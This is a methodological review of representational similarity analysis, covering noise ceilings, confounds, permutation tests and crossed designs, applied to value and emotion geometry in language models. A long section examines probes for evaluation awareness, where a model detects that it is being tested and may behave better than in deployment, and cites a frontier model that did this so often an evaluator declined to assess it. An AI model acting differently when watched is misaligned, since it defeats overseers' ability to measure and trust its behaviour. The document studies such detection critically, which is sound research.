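Take a study of 20 values with 40 texts for each. The researcher randomly splits each value's texts into two halves, averages the activations in each half, and builds two RDMs of 190 distances. The correlation between these RDMs, averaged over many random splits, is the split-half reliability. Suppose it is 0.60. Each half contains only 20 texts per value, so the full set should be more reliable. If the two RDMs are averaged, their common structure stays the same while the variance of their independent noise halves, which gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

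reliability = 2r / (1 + r) = 1.20 / 1.60 = 0.75

This value, 0.75, is the expected correlation between the averaged RDM and another equally noisy one. It is only approximate if the researcher pools the texts before computing distances. A hypothesis matrix has no sampling noise, so its correlation with the averaged RDM can be higher, up to √0.75 = 0.87. A hypothesis that correlates at 0.60 with the activations would reach 69% of this ceiling and explain 48% of the reproducible variance, compared with 36% of the total variance.

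Researchers differ on whether to take the square root. *Temporal dynamics of visual representations in the infant brain* takes it, while *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) defines the split-half ceiling as 2r/(1 + r). Without the root, the formula gives the limit on the share of variance explained, but it is too low as a limit on the correlation with a noise-free hypothesis. Dividing a correlation by this lower ceiling therefore makes the hypothesis look better than it is. In the example, dividing 0.60 by 0.75 gives 0.80 instead of the correct 0.69.

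### Repeated samples of true and false sentences

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, applied this approach to 14 models with up to about 3 billion parameters. For each of 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer, Vicidomini used 60 pairs of true and false sentences to find the main direction in which their activations differ. Vicidomini then computed the cosine between every pair of directions. Doing this for four random samples of sentences gave four cosine matrices per model.

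Matrices from the same model had an average correlation of 0.59 to 0.87, depending on the model. Much of the noise came from facts the models had not learned, for which there was no clear direction to find. When Vicidomini kept only the kinds of fact for which a direction separated true from false sentences reasonably well, reliability rose to between 0.76 and 0.92. For OLMo-2-1B, it rose from 0.59 to 0.91, although only 13 of the 33 kinds remained. An earlier version of the analysis with only eight kinds of fact had a reliability of 0.53.

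When both matrices are noisy, as when comparing two models, the ceiling is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90, it is 0.85. After division by this ceiling, the average correlation between models was 0.80. The two models in a pair should also receive different samples of sentences, since chance features of a shared sample can make them look alike. Vicidomini reports this effect for only one pair of models, where it was small, about 0.035.

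### A confound can be perfectly reliable

A noise ceiling reflects all the structure in an RDM that repeats across sets of texts, whatever its cause. Suppose that 20% of the variance in an RDM comes from the concept, 40% from wording, and 40% from accidents of the particular texts, and that the three are unrelated. If concept and wording are linked in the same way in every set of texts, a second set will reproduce both parts. The reliability is then 0.60, and the ceiling on the correlation with the RDM is 0.77. A matrix based only on wording correlates with the RDM at 0.63, while one based only on the concept reaches just 0.45.

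Now suppose a different author writes each set, and the authors use unrelated vocabulary for each concept. The wording part no longer repeats across sets, so the reliability falls to 0.20 and the ceiling to 0.45. The concept matrix still scores 0.45, which now equals the ceiling. The better design has the lower ceiling, so a high ceiling is not evidence that the geometry reflects meaning.

Paraphrases control for a wording confound only if they change the wording that could explain the result. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a subspace that separates correct from incorrect answers in Qwen2-7B. To rule out style as the cause, it presents each answer in five versions, such as "The answer is:" or "Simply put," followed by the answer. The variance between correct and incorrect answers was 17 times the variance between versions. But all five versions contain the original answer word for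 word, so this test would not remove any difference in vocabulary between correct and incorrect answers.

Vicidomini's samples may also share a confound, because three of the kinds of fact (mother tongue, languages spoken and official language) have names of languages as their answers in every sample. Vicidomini argues that the arrangement cannot be lexical because it is absent from the embedding layer, where every pair of directions has a cosine of exactly 1. However, the analysis uses the activation at the full stop ending each sentence, and a full stop has the same vector in every sentence before the first layer, so this control could not have detected lexical structure. A control at an early layer showed almost no agreement between models. This is better evidence, but little information from the answer may have reached the full stop by then. Running the analysis on static vectors for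 the answer words would be a more direct test.

Agreement between models has the same limitation when they all process the same texts. Jeong found that RDMs of 21 emotions from five model families correlated at 0.74 to 0.92, but every model processed the same passages.

### Structure from the task design

An analysis can also produce reliable structure from no signal. In *Representational structure or task structure?*, Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) re-examined a brain-imaging experiment in which people moved through 16 task states. The task's rules about which states could follow which divided the states into three groups. The RDM from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in decisions, showed the same three groups, as if the region represented the task's structure.

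The researchers then replaced the brain recordings with random numbers and ran the same analysis. The groups appeared again. The similarity matrix from the random numbers explained 84% of the variance in the matrix from the real recordings, plus or minus 12 percentage points.

The groups came from the timing of the task. The blood response that a scanner measures peaks about six seconds after the neural activity, so responses to successive states overlap, and researchers separate them by regression. If X is a table of the expected response to each state over time, β the true activity patterns and ε the noise, the regression gives

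estimated patterns = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

The error term contains X, so states whose responses overlap in time get correlated errors even when the noise is completely random. These correlations look like relations between the brain's representations.

The usual safeguards would probably have missed this bias. It is much the same in everyone who performs the same task, so it would raise a noise ceiling computed across participants. It could also pass a permutation test, because the similarities do follow the groups. A better warning was that other brain regions showed similar structure. Cai and colleagues propose a Bayesian method that estimates the similarities directly from the raw recordings. It greatly reduces the bias but doesn't fully remove it when the signal is very weak.

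Some steps in analyzing language models, such as subtracting a shared baseline, can create structure, much as the delayed blood response can in fMRI. To check for this, researchers can replace the activations with random vectors and repeat every later step. Critics did something similar when they used random words to reproduce the right angles reported in Gemma.

### When pipelines disagree

Two researchers can study the same emotions in the same model and still get unrelated geometries. Jeong compared two pipelines that both read a model's activations while it wrote about an emotion. They differed in eight settings:

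- the number of prompts
- the number of texts per prompt
- whether the model chose its words at random
- the maximum length of the text
- the token position
- the layer
- whether the prompt used the chat format
- the baseline subtracted from each vector

The resulting RDMs correlated at 0.02 in Mistral 7B and 0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B. Hollowell cites this result in explaining why the Gemma replication used the original study's settings without tuning them.

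Other changes also had large effects. When the models read passages instead of writing them, the results had correlations of 0.09 and 0.36 with those from the writing pipeline. Storing the models' parameters at lower numerical precision gave correlations of 0.22 and 0.53. Part of the precision effect may come from differences in the texts, because a tiny numerical difference can change one word and then everything the model writes after it.

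These figures do not show that the settings changed the underlying geometry, though they are alarming for anyone comparing published emotion vectors. One of the two pipelines used a single prompt and a single text per emotion, so its RDM may be mostly noise. If its reliability were 0.10 and the other pipeline's were 0.80, two measurements of the same geometry would correlate at only √(0.10 × 0.80) = 0.28. Jeong changed all eight settings together, so the result does not show which ones matter. The paper also defines the two pipelines inconsistently, and under one definition the comparison would include a change in numerical precision.

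*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) shows how to rule out noise as the reason for a low correlation, though its data are answers rather than activations. It measures how irrelevant context changes eight models' answers to each question in a benchmark, and finds that these changes are almost uncorrelated across models. On MMLU-Pro, each model's pattern of changes had a reliability of at least 0.75 after the Spearman–Brown correction. If all the models had the same true pattern, their measured patterns would have correlated at about 0.75 or more, so noise alone cannot explain correlations near zero.

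### What counts as chance

The usual permutation test shuffles texts rather than distances, which can matter a lot when one text is unusual. Suppose that one of 20 texts contains a table and is far from the other 19, which are all equally far apart. A hypothesis matrix also singles out one text. If that happens to be the text with the table, the distance and hypothesis matrices correlate perfectly.

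Shuffling the text labels reproduces this coincidence one time in 20, which is correct because the only coincidence is that the same text out of 20 stands out in both matrices. Shuffling the 190 distances separately would put the chance of a perfect match below one in 10²⁵. The standard formula for the significance of a correlation also wrongly treats the distances as independent. A figure in Jeong's paper gives a p-value of 7.7 × 10⁻⁵¹ for the agreement between two models on 21 emotions, though the text explains why such a value would be invalid and therefore reports none. The correlation of 0.81 is unlikely to be due to chance, but 21 emotions are too few to justify that degree of certainty.

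A label-shuffling test needs enough items to produce small p-values. Five items, such as the five moral foundations in one theory of moral psychology, have only 120 possible orders, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/120. The toolbox by Nili and colleagues requires at least 20 items for this test.

The shuffled analysis also has to repeat every choice the researcher made using the data. Vicidomini picked the best of 29 layers for separating true from false sentences, and the direction there had an AUC of 0.94. Chance would be 0.50 for a layer chosen in advance. When Vicidomini randomly swapped the true and false labels and picked the best layer again each time, the AUC averaged 0.59 and exceeded 0.66 in 5% of runs. The real score is far above this, but a score of 0.62 would have been consistent with chance, even though it is above 0.50.

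### Testing for more than a confound

A significant permutation test rules out only that two matrices are unrelated. Partial RSA is more useful because it tests whether the hypothesis matrix V is related to the activation matrix M beyond what the lexical matrix L explains, but statisticians disagree about how to do the permutations for this test.

Ideally, the shuffled data would keep M's relation to L and V's relation to L while breaking any remaining relation between M and V. Shuffling the labels in M, the simplest method for partial RSA, also breaks M's relation to L. Another method subtracts from M whatever L predicts, shuffles the remainder and adds the prediction back. This keeps both relations, but it assumes that the remainders are interchangeable between texts. They may not be if, for example, short texts have noisier activations than long ones. A conclusion that depends on which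 method the researcher uses is not secure.

Even the simple test assumes that texts are interchangeable, and texts written in batches are not. Suppose a language model writes 100 texts about ten values in ten batches, one for each value. If the researcher shuffles the texts individually, any style shared within a batch makes the clusters look more surprising than they are. Shuffling whole batches avoids this problem, but every shuffle produces the same hypothesis matrix, in which texts from the same batch are close, so the test can never give a significant result. That is the correct outcome, because the design cannot separate the effect of the value from the effect of the batch. To separate them, the researcher needs several batches per value.

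### New items as well as new prompts

More texts about the same 20 values make a researcher more certain about those values, but not about others. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) simulated two hypotheses that fitted the brain equally well over 1,000 items. Each simulated experiment used a smaller sample of the items, on which one hypothesis fitted better by chance. This chance advantage could appear statistically significant in tests that allowed only for differences between participants. Adding participants made these false positives more common, and their rate reached 60% with 40 participants. Adding paraphrases of the same items in a study of language models carries the same risk.

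The remedy is a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing data, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the score varies. If an item appears twice in a sample, the analysis leaves out the distance between the two copies, which is always zero. To cover new participants and new items at once, the researcher has to resample both, but this exaggerates the uncertainty. Let P be the variance due to the choice of participants (or, for a language model, sets of prompts), I the variance due to the choice of items, and N the variance due to measurement noise:

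| What the bootstrap resamples | Variance it finds |
|---|---|
| Participants or prompt sets only | P + N |
| Items only | I + N |
| Both | P + I + 3N |

The true variance is P + I + N. Schütt and colleagues recover it by adding the first two rows, doubling the sum and subtracting the third. In their simulations, this method was accurate with at least 20 participants and 40 items. Many studies of values or emotions in language models have fewer than 40 items.

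The choice of items also determines which distinctions the ceiling applies to. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 language models on sentences from the web and found that their RDMs correlated at about 0.53, but at only about 0.10 when they counted only pairs of close neighbours. Some of this drop is expected, because close pairs differ little in distance, so noise makes up more of the variation. But a ceiling computed over a broad mixture of topics will be too high for a claim about a fine distinction, such as that between honesty and loyalty. The researcher has to estimate it again from texts about those two values alone.

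## Separating format from meaning by design: the case of evaluation awareness

Statistical adjustment takes the texts as they are, including any overlap between the concept and the surface feature. A crossed design removes that overlap before the analysis by using texts in which the two vary independently. Neuroscientists have used such designs to separate an object's category from its shape. In 2026, researchers applied the same idea to evaluation awareness, the claim that a language model internally represents being tested.

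### Why crossing is stronger than adjustment

In an earlier example, the texts about power formed a tight cluster only because they were long. A crossed version would have equal numbers of short and long texts on each topic. The long texts would still cluster, but half of them would be about honesty, so length could not produce a cluster for power.

In terms of the three matrices used for partial RSA, crossing brings the correlation between the values matrix V and the surface matrix L to about zero. The partial correlation with the activation matrix M then becomes

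r(M,V given L) = r(M,V) / √(1 − r(M,L)²)

The numerator no longer contains L. If the model tracks only the surface feature, r(M,V) and the partial correlation are both zero, however badly the researcher has measured L. Crossing therefore prevents residual confounding from that feature. It also leaves no shared variance to divide between V and L, since the variance they explain together is the sum of what each explains alone.

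This design controls only for the features that the researcher has crossed. Balancing length does not remove differences in vocabulary, which need their own control, such as matched moral and non-moral pairs.

### Six categories by nine shapes

Photographs of animals differ from photographs of tools in shape as well as category. Researchers often adjust for this with a computer model of the visual features, but Bracci and Op de Beeck argue in *Dissociations and associations between shape and category representations* that such models never capture the features fully. They instead built a set of 54 greyscale images in which each of six categories (minerals, animals, fruit and vegetables, musical instruments, sports articles and tools) has one image of each of nine shapes. Sixteen people arranged the images by shape and again by category, and the two resulting matrices correlated at −0.01.

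A grid with one item per cell has a small built-in bias. No two of the 54 images share both category and shape, so idealised matrices of zeros and ones for the two properties would correlate at −0.14. A system that tracked only shape would score slightly below zero on category. The bias therefore makes a false category effect less likely.

Bracci and Op de Beeck compared people's judgements of shape and category with activity in 15 brain regions. Activity in early visual areas matched shape but not category. Activity in several regions further forward matched both, and in some parietal and frontal regions it matched only category. Images with the same shape always belonged to different categories, so shape could not have produced these category effects.

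Image-recognition networks show a similar progression. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) found that, in four networks, the match with object category stayed near or below the significance threshold until the last few layers and peaked at 0.24 to 0.37 in the final layer. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) had already found that one of these networks separated natural from man-made objects almost perfectly, although it had been trained to name fewer than half of the 54 objects.

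Zeman and colleagues also show why researchers should check that the crossing worked. In one image set, simple descriptors of each image's edges and layout predicted its shape 69% of the time but its category only 10%, below the chance level of 17%. In a second set, which crossed animals and other objects with elongated and compact shapes, people's shape and category judgements correlated at 0.48, so the researchers had to use partial correlation.

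Even with a crossed design, decoding and geometry can give different results. Bougou, Vanhoyland and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category*, showed the 54 images to three patients with electrode arrays in their visual cortex. The RDMs from all four arrays correlated with shape (0.10 to 0.20) and not with category (0.03 at most), yet linear classifiers could decode category from every array.

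Two controls, both relevant to the language-model studies below, make the decoding result convincing. The classifiers still worked when the researchers trained them on some shapes and tested them on others, though less well in two arrays. When they sorted the images into arbitrary groups, accuracy fell to chance.

### What the usual probes compare

A model that recognises a test could behave better during it than in ordinary use (deployment). Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being evaluated.

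In many settings, models rarely write that they recognize a test, so researchers look for this recognition in their activations. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, uses a method from Nguyen and colleagues (2025). The method takes about 200 questions, such as whether the model knows it is undergoing a benchmark test, and appends either the answer that fits a test or the one that fits deployment. The probe is the difference between the mean activations at the answer letter for these two kinds of answers. Manek then used the probe to score 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from tests and half from deployment. Across 11 models, the AUC for separating the two groups at the best layer ranged from 0.59 to 0.87.

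The test prompts in that dataset are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the deployment prompts are real requests from users. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that a classifier that only counts words separates the two with an AUC of 0.993. Its most useful words included "choice" and "choices" for tests and "write" and "message" for deployment. The lexical floor is therefore close to the maximum AUC of 1. The comparison with the probes is not quite fair, because the word-count classifier learned from the dataset's own labels and the probes did not.

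Noël's second check avoids this problem. It keeps the published method but randomly swaps which answer in each pair counts as the test answer, which makes the resulting direction meaningless. In four Qwen 2.5 models, each tested with two prompt layouts, the scores of these meaningless directions were 70 to 116% as far from chance as those of the published directions, partly because the method picks the best of dozens of layers. No model's published direction clearly beat its meaningless ones under both layouts.

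Heidari and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using deployment prompts from WildChat (a collection of real conversations) and test prompts from MASK (an honesty benchmark). The best layer of every model reached an AUC above 0.7, and random directions did not explain the result. But the two sources differ in format as well as context, and comparing against random directions does not control for format.

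### Crossing context with format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, broke this link in March with a two-by-two design. The model was Llama 3.1 8B. The "standard" probe learned from benchmark questions and ordinary chat, as in earlier work, with the lengths matched. The "paired" probe learned from all four kinds of text. The last two columns give the percentage of texts that each probe classified as evaluation:

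| Context | Format | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Benchmark | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation | Casual | Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment | Casual | Users' first messages from ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment | Benchmark | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

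The standard probe's output tracked format almost perfectly and did not depend on context. Layout mattered more than tone, since the probe classified almost none of the user messages as evaluation when Devbunova had them rewritten in formal academic prose without a benchmark template. The pattern was nearly the same at every reported layer.

The model may still represent context. Format and context predicted the training labels equally well, and the probe settled on format.

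Devbunova concludes that the paired probe recovers a genuine context signal. The 7.2% is encouraging, but the design allows a simpler explanation. Each cell comes from its own source or rewriting process, so the activations probably form four clusters. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary can nearly always separate any two of four distinct clusters from the other two. So the probe could learn which sources have which label, even if the two evaluation sources had nothing in common.

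Bougou and colleagues' controls would distinguish these explanations. A researcher could train a probe only on the two benchmark-format cells and test it on the two casual ones. The researcher could also train a second probe on a meaningless split that groups benchmark questions with casual user messages and the remaining two cells together. If the second probe also succeeded, the paired probe's accuracy would not be evidence of a context signal. Devbunova reports neither test and evaluates the paired probe on held-out texts from the same four sources.

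One result goes beyond those sources and counts against the paired probe. Devbunova applied both probes to 920 free-form prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. Both probes classified every prompt as deployment, although all of them are test items. This failure is not decisive, because a plain harmful request may contain no sign that it comes from a test.

A multiple-choice layout is itself a sign that the model is being tested, so removing every effect of format risks over-control. The crossed design therefore tests the narrower claim that the model represents something about testing beyond the layout.

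### Several capacities or several prompts?

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (June 2026), Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues extended the comparison to 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. When the models first judged whether conversations came from tests, 24 beat chance, and the best AUC was 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's crossed texts, the best AUC was only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, so their apparent skill was mostly sensitivity to format.

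Nayan and colleagues trained a probe on the models' activations for prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset and tested it on rewritten versions of other prompts from that dataset. The rewrites reduced Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 58% to 34% when it answered in words, but the probe's AUC stayed at 0.98 or above. They conclude that the representation persists when the behaviour fails.

Noël's word-count result weakens this evidence. The two classes in that dataset differ in subject and vocabulary as well as layout. Rewrites that preserve meaning also preserve the subject, so a probe that tracked only the subject could still separate the classes after rewriting. The crossed texts are a better test, and their evidence for a signal independent of format depends on the paired probe.

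Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures of evaluation awareness across models. Only one of the 15 correlations was significant. Models that were better at recognising tests changed their responses to harmful requests less when the framing changed (−0.79). Their ability to recognise tests was almost unrelated to the probe score (−0.11) and to performance on the crossed texts (−0.18). Nayan and colleagues conclude that evaluation awareness is at least three weakly related things: an internal signal, a behavioural skill that mostly tracks format, and how easily rewording changes that skill.

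Low correlations can also come from unreliable measures. Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of announcing deployment, keeping the task text identical, and built a direction from each of the 36 combinations. Two directions from the same combination but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different combinations had an average cosine of 0.37.

Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores, and much of the rest arose because changes in wording affected the models differently. Noël's estimates imply that two versions of the same probe score, each with its own wording and test items, would correlate across models at 0.01 to 0.26, depending on the model family. The near-zero correlations with the probe score are therefore weak evidence that the capacities are separate. The gap between ordinary conversations and crossed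 texts within the same model is stronger evidence, because it does not depend on ranking the models.

### How reliance on format changes with scale

Researchers also disagree about whether larger models are more aware that they are being tested. Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that probe scores rise with model size. Manek found no steady trend in Qwen 2.5 and a decline in Gemma 2, from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion.

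Noël reproduced both positive and negative trends with model size by changing only the wording. Across the four smallest Qwen 2.5 models, the correlation between score and size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, and was positive for 21 of the 36 combinations and negative for 15. Four models are very few, but a given wording produced similar slopes on separate halves of the test items. Chaudhary and colleagues' positive trend across 15 models held after correcting for the choice of the best layer, falling only from 0.60 to 0.56.

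Manek also reports that the best layer moves from late in smaller models to early in larger ones, and suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly. The peak's location is uncertain, since it moved across a median of 26% of the layers when Noël resampled the test items. An early peak may also have a simpler cause. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the peak is at a relative depth of 0.021, which is the first of 48 layers. Manek records activations as they enter a layer, so by that numbering these are the fixed token embeddings, and the AUC of 0.754 would be a static embedding baseline.

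Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked in September what the models rely on. They had six models classify prompts as tests or deployment and explain their reasoning, and used a larger model to sort the explanations:

| Model | Parameters | Format | Artificial details | Recognised benchmark | Reasoning about purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
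| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 43.5% | 52.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.8 billion | 38.5% | 51.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 35.5% | 58.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 30.5% | 39.0% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 33.5% | 32.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 14 billion | 28.0% | 32.0% | 17.5% | 19.5% |

Singh and Chaudhary count format and artificial details, such as a city called Exampleville, as structural cues. These cues made up at least 90% of the reasons in the three smallest models and 60 to 66% in the two largest. Artificial details declined much more than format did. Recognition of known benchmarks made up nearly half of what replaced the structural cues, and it depends more on memory than on understanding the context.

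Explanations may also misrepresent how a model reached its answer. A second method, which estimates how much each input token contributes to the answer, supports the trend in the two Phi-3 models. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total estimated contribution in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one. The larger model therefore draws on more of the text, but this does not show that it understands the text's purpose.

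The trend limits what we can infer about large models from small ones. Noël's word-count score depends only on the texts, so it applies to any model. Devbunova's 94.5%, however, comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model, and a much larger model might give context more weight. A clean result in a small model would also not rule out a dependence on format in a larger one. None of these crossed tests covers a model with more than 32 billion parameters, so they leave the question open for frontier models.

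Training a model to follow instructions also affects how well it recognizes tests. Nayan and colleagues found that this training raised AUC by 0.05 to 0.17, while each tenfold increase in parameters raised it by only about 0.07. A small model without instruction training therefore differs from a deployed system in both respects.

### What rewriting can break

Natural texts seldom fill every cell of a crossed design, so researchers have language models rewrite them. Devbunova used DeepSeek-V3 to turn user messages into benchmark questions. At first the model sometimes filled in the answers too, which real benchmark prompts do not include. The standard probe classified 55 to 70% of these rewrites as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to 94–95%. The added answers had hidden part of the format effect, so rewriting errors can make a confound look smaller as well as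 larger.

Other artefacts may remain. Only the deployment texts in benchmark format came from DeepSeek-V3, so the paired probe could have learned to associate that model's style with deployment. Rewriting the texts in all four cells with the same model would give them a common style. The rewriting also narrowed the range of topics, because Devbunova kept only messages that could become questions about knowledge, science or mathematics.

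Rewriting can even change the property the researcher wants to hold constant. When a researcher turns a user's request into a question with four options, little may remain to show that it came from a user. It is then reasonable to classify the text as a test, since its label records only its origin. To check for this, people could judge the context and format of the rewritten texts separately, as they judged category and shape for the 54 images.

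Singh and Chaudhary deliberately changed context by instructing a model to rewrite test prompts to sound like real use, for example by adding realistic names or turning them into workplace messages. On average, this changed the classification of 48% of prompts from test to deployment. Because the rewrites altered both format and apparent purpose, the result does not show which change mattered.

Even a neutral paraphrase can lower a model's accuracy. Nayan and colleagues found that their mildest rewrites did so significantly in 13 of 36 models, so a study that changes format needs a comparison set of rewrites that keep the original format.

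Noël places different framings around the same task text instead of rewriting it, and checks that the text is identical down to the last character. Noël added this check after corrupted line endings changed a result. The wording of the frame can still confound the results, but the researcher can address this by using many frames. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably would take about nine or ten frames, but no number would be enough for the Qwen 2.5 models, whose average scores hardly differed.

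## Claims about value clusters

A researcher can cross a prompt's layout with its context by rewriting one and keeping the other. Human values are harder to separate from wording, because people who care about security tend to talk about safety, risk and protection. Most studies of values in language models therefore rely on a different test: whether the geometry matches a psychological theory about which values belong together. (Values here are things people hold important. The "value axis" that some researchers report tracks a model's expected success instead.)

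### Two theories as hypothesis matrices

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values arranges values in a circle. Neighbours are compatible, such as benevolence (caring for one's own group) and universalism (caring for everyone). Values on opposite sides conflict, such as self-direction and conformity. A version with 20 values places them 18° apart, so the predicted similarity of two values k steps apart is

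similarity = cos(k × 18°)

The similarity is 0.95 for neighbouring values, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposite values. The hypothesis matrix here contains these similarities for all 190 pairs of values, instead of distances.

Moral Foundations Theory makes a coarser prediction. One version traces moral judgement to six foundations: care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind groups together. Its hypothesis matrix has a 1 for the six pairs of foundations in the same category and a 0 for the nine pairs in different categories.

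### The circle in Qwen and Llama

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian et al., 2026) tested the circle on 26,428 items, each with a question, an answer that appeals to one value and a neutral answer. Almost 97% of the items come from a collection of real arguments that annotators had labeled with the values behind them. Each argument's conclusion became the question, its human-written premise became the value-based answer, and a language model wrote the neutral answer.

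For each value, the researchers used 200 items to compute a difference-of-means vector between the two kinds of answer. They subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one and compared the cosines between the resulting vectors with the circle. Spearman's correlation was 0.46 in Qwen3.5 9B and 0.50 in Llama 3.1 8B. A variant that first breaks activations into sparse features scored 0.51 in Qwen and 0.42 in Llama. Three other methods, which adjust a vector until the model prefers the value-based answer, scored between −0.05 and 0.12.

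Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that the difference-of-means vectors capture meaningful structure and that the optimised vectors may rely on shortcuts. But the same pattern would appear if the circle came from the subject matter and vocabulary of the texts, which a difference of means preserves. An optimised vector need not preserve them, because it only has to change the model's choice.

The reported p-values are as low as 10⁻¹³, but their calculation wrongly assumes that the 190 pairs are independent. A correlation of 0.5 would probably still be significant in a test that shuffles the 20 values, though with a much larger p-value.

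The researchers also repeated the analysis on three other sets of items:

| Correlation with the circle | Original | New items | Paraphrased | More single-value items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, difference of means | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Qwen, sparse features | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Qwen, raw activations | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Llama, difference of means | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
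| Llama, sparse features | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Llama, raw activations | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The new items show that the result does not depend on one particular sample. For the paraphrases, a model rewrote the question and both answers, which also removed the difference between human and machine prose. But a paraphrased argument keeps its topic, such as forests, and its new words have static vectors close to those of the old ones. Abootorabi and colleagues did not compare the geometry with word overlap or static word vectors, or use partial correlation, so the contribution of vocabulary is unknown.

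The last column points to another problem. The collection has 9,324 arguments but supplied 25,517 items, so a typical argument appears under two or three values. Suppose that a model represents two values as unrelated directions a and b of equal length, and that a fraction m of the texts for each value also express the other. The two vectors are then a + m × b and b + m × a, and their cosine is

2m / (1 + m²)

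When m is one quarter, this is 0.47, even though the model represents the values as unrelated. The choice of texts would have built the annotators' sense of which values go together into the geometry.

To check whether arguments with several values had inflated the correlation, the researchers favored arguments with a single value when building a new set, but these were scarce and made up only about half of it. Even so, the Qwen correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.32. The score for raw activations also fell, and the researchers attribute both drops partly to the change of sample. However, the raw activations come from the same texts, so arguments with several values would have inflated both scores.

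The effect of model size is better evidence for the circle. In the Qwen3.5 family, the difference-of-means score rose steadily from 0.25 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.46 at 9 billion. The texts were the same for every model, so simple word overlap doesn't readily explain the rise. But larger models may also represent the subjects of the arguments better, which would raise the score too.

### What names and definitions can supply

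A geometry can match the circle fairly well without being circular. Four of the 20 values are kinds of universalism, and self-direction, power, security, conformity and benevolence each come in two kinds, so 11 pairs of values share a name. The values in each pair are at most three steps apart on the circle. A matrix with a 1 for these 11 pairs and a 0 for the other 179 correlates with the circle at 0.35.

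That matrix contains no order around the circle and no opposition between values. The original scores of 0.46 to 0.51 are above 0.35, so shared names alone cannot explain them. The Qwen scores with more single-value arguments are below 0.35, as is the difference-of-means score of 0.24 for instruction-tuned Qwen. Leaving out the 11 pairs would show whether the remaining values follow the circle.

The definitions of the values can also produce some of the circular order. The list that Abootorabi and colleagues use defines "face" as "security and power through maintaining public image", and face sits between power and security on the circle. The definitions of both kinds of security begin with "safety", and those of both kinds of benevolence mention the in-group. If a language model writes test texts from such definitions, it will probably reuse their vocabulary. Texts for neighbouring values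 would then share words or near-synonyms, and averaged word vectors could reproduce part of the circle.

In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) used prompts that carry this risk. They gave GPT-4o the name and a short definition of each of Schwartz's ten broader values and asked for texts that promote it. The prompt for security included "safety, stability, and harmony". For each value, they then trained a linear classifier on 100 pairs of texts and used its weights as the value's vector.

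The researchers checked the vocabulary of their texts about security. When they simply asked for texts for and against it, 22 of the 25 most frequent words on each side were missing from the other side's top 25. Words such as "digital" and "online" marked the positive texts, because security often means computer security. They then had GPT-4o turn each positive text into its opposite while keeping the scenario and sentence structure. This reduced the 22 words to eight, including "safe", "secure" and "peace". The control therefore removed much of the irrelevant subject matter but kept the vocabulary of security itself.

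Jin and colleagues also identified the output words that each vector promotes most. These included "conformity" and "compliance" for the conformity vector, and "universal" for the universalism vector. The researchers take this as a sign that the vectors represent the intended values, but a vector that represented little more than the value's name would give the same result.

### Why opposites can look alike

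In a heat map of the ten vectors in Llama 2 7B, Jin and colleagues found that values from the same part of the circle tended to be similar. Some opposing values, such as security and self-direction, were also close. They conclude that the model's understanding of values partly conflicts with that of humans.

The prompts offer a simpler explanation. Every positive text had to celebrate a value, ideally with a satisfying conclusion, and every negative text had to resist it. All ten vectors may therefore share a component for embracing an ideal. If this component is as long as the part specific to each value, and the specific parts of security and self-direction have a cosine of −0.3, then the full vectors have a cosine of

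(1 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.35

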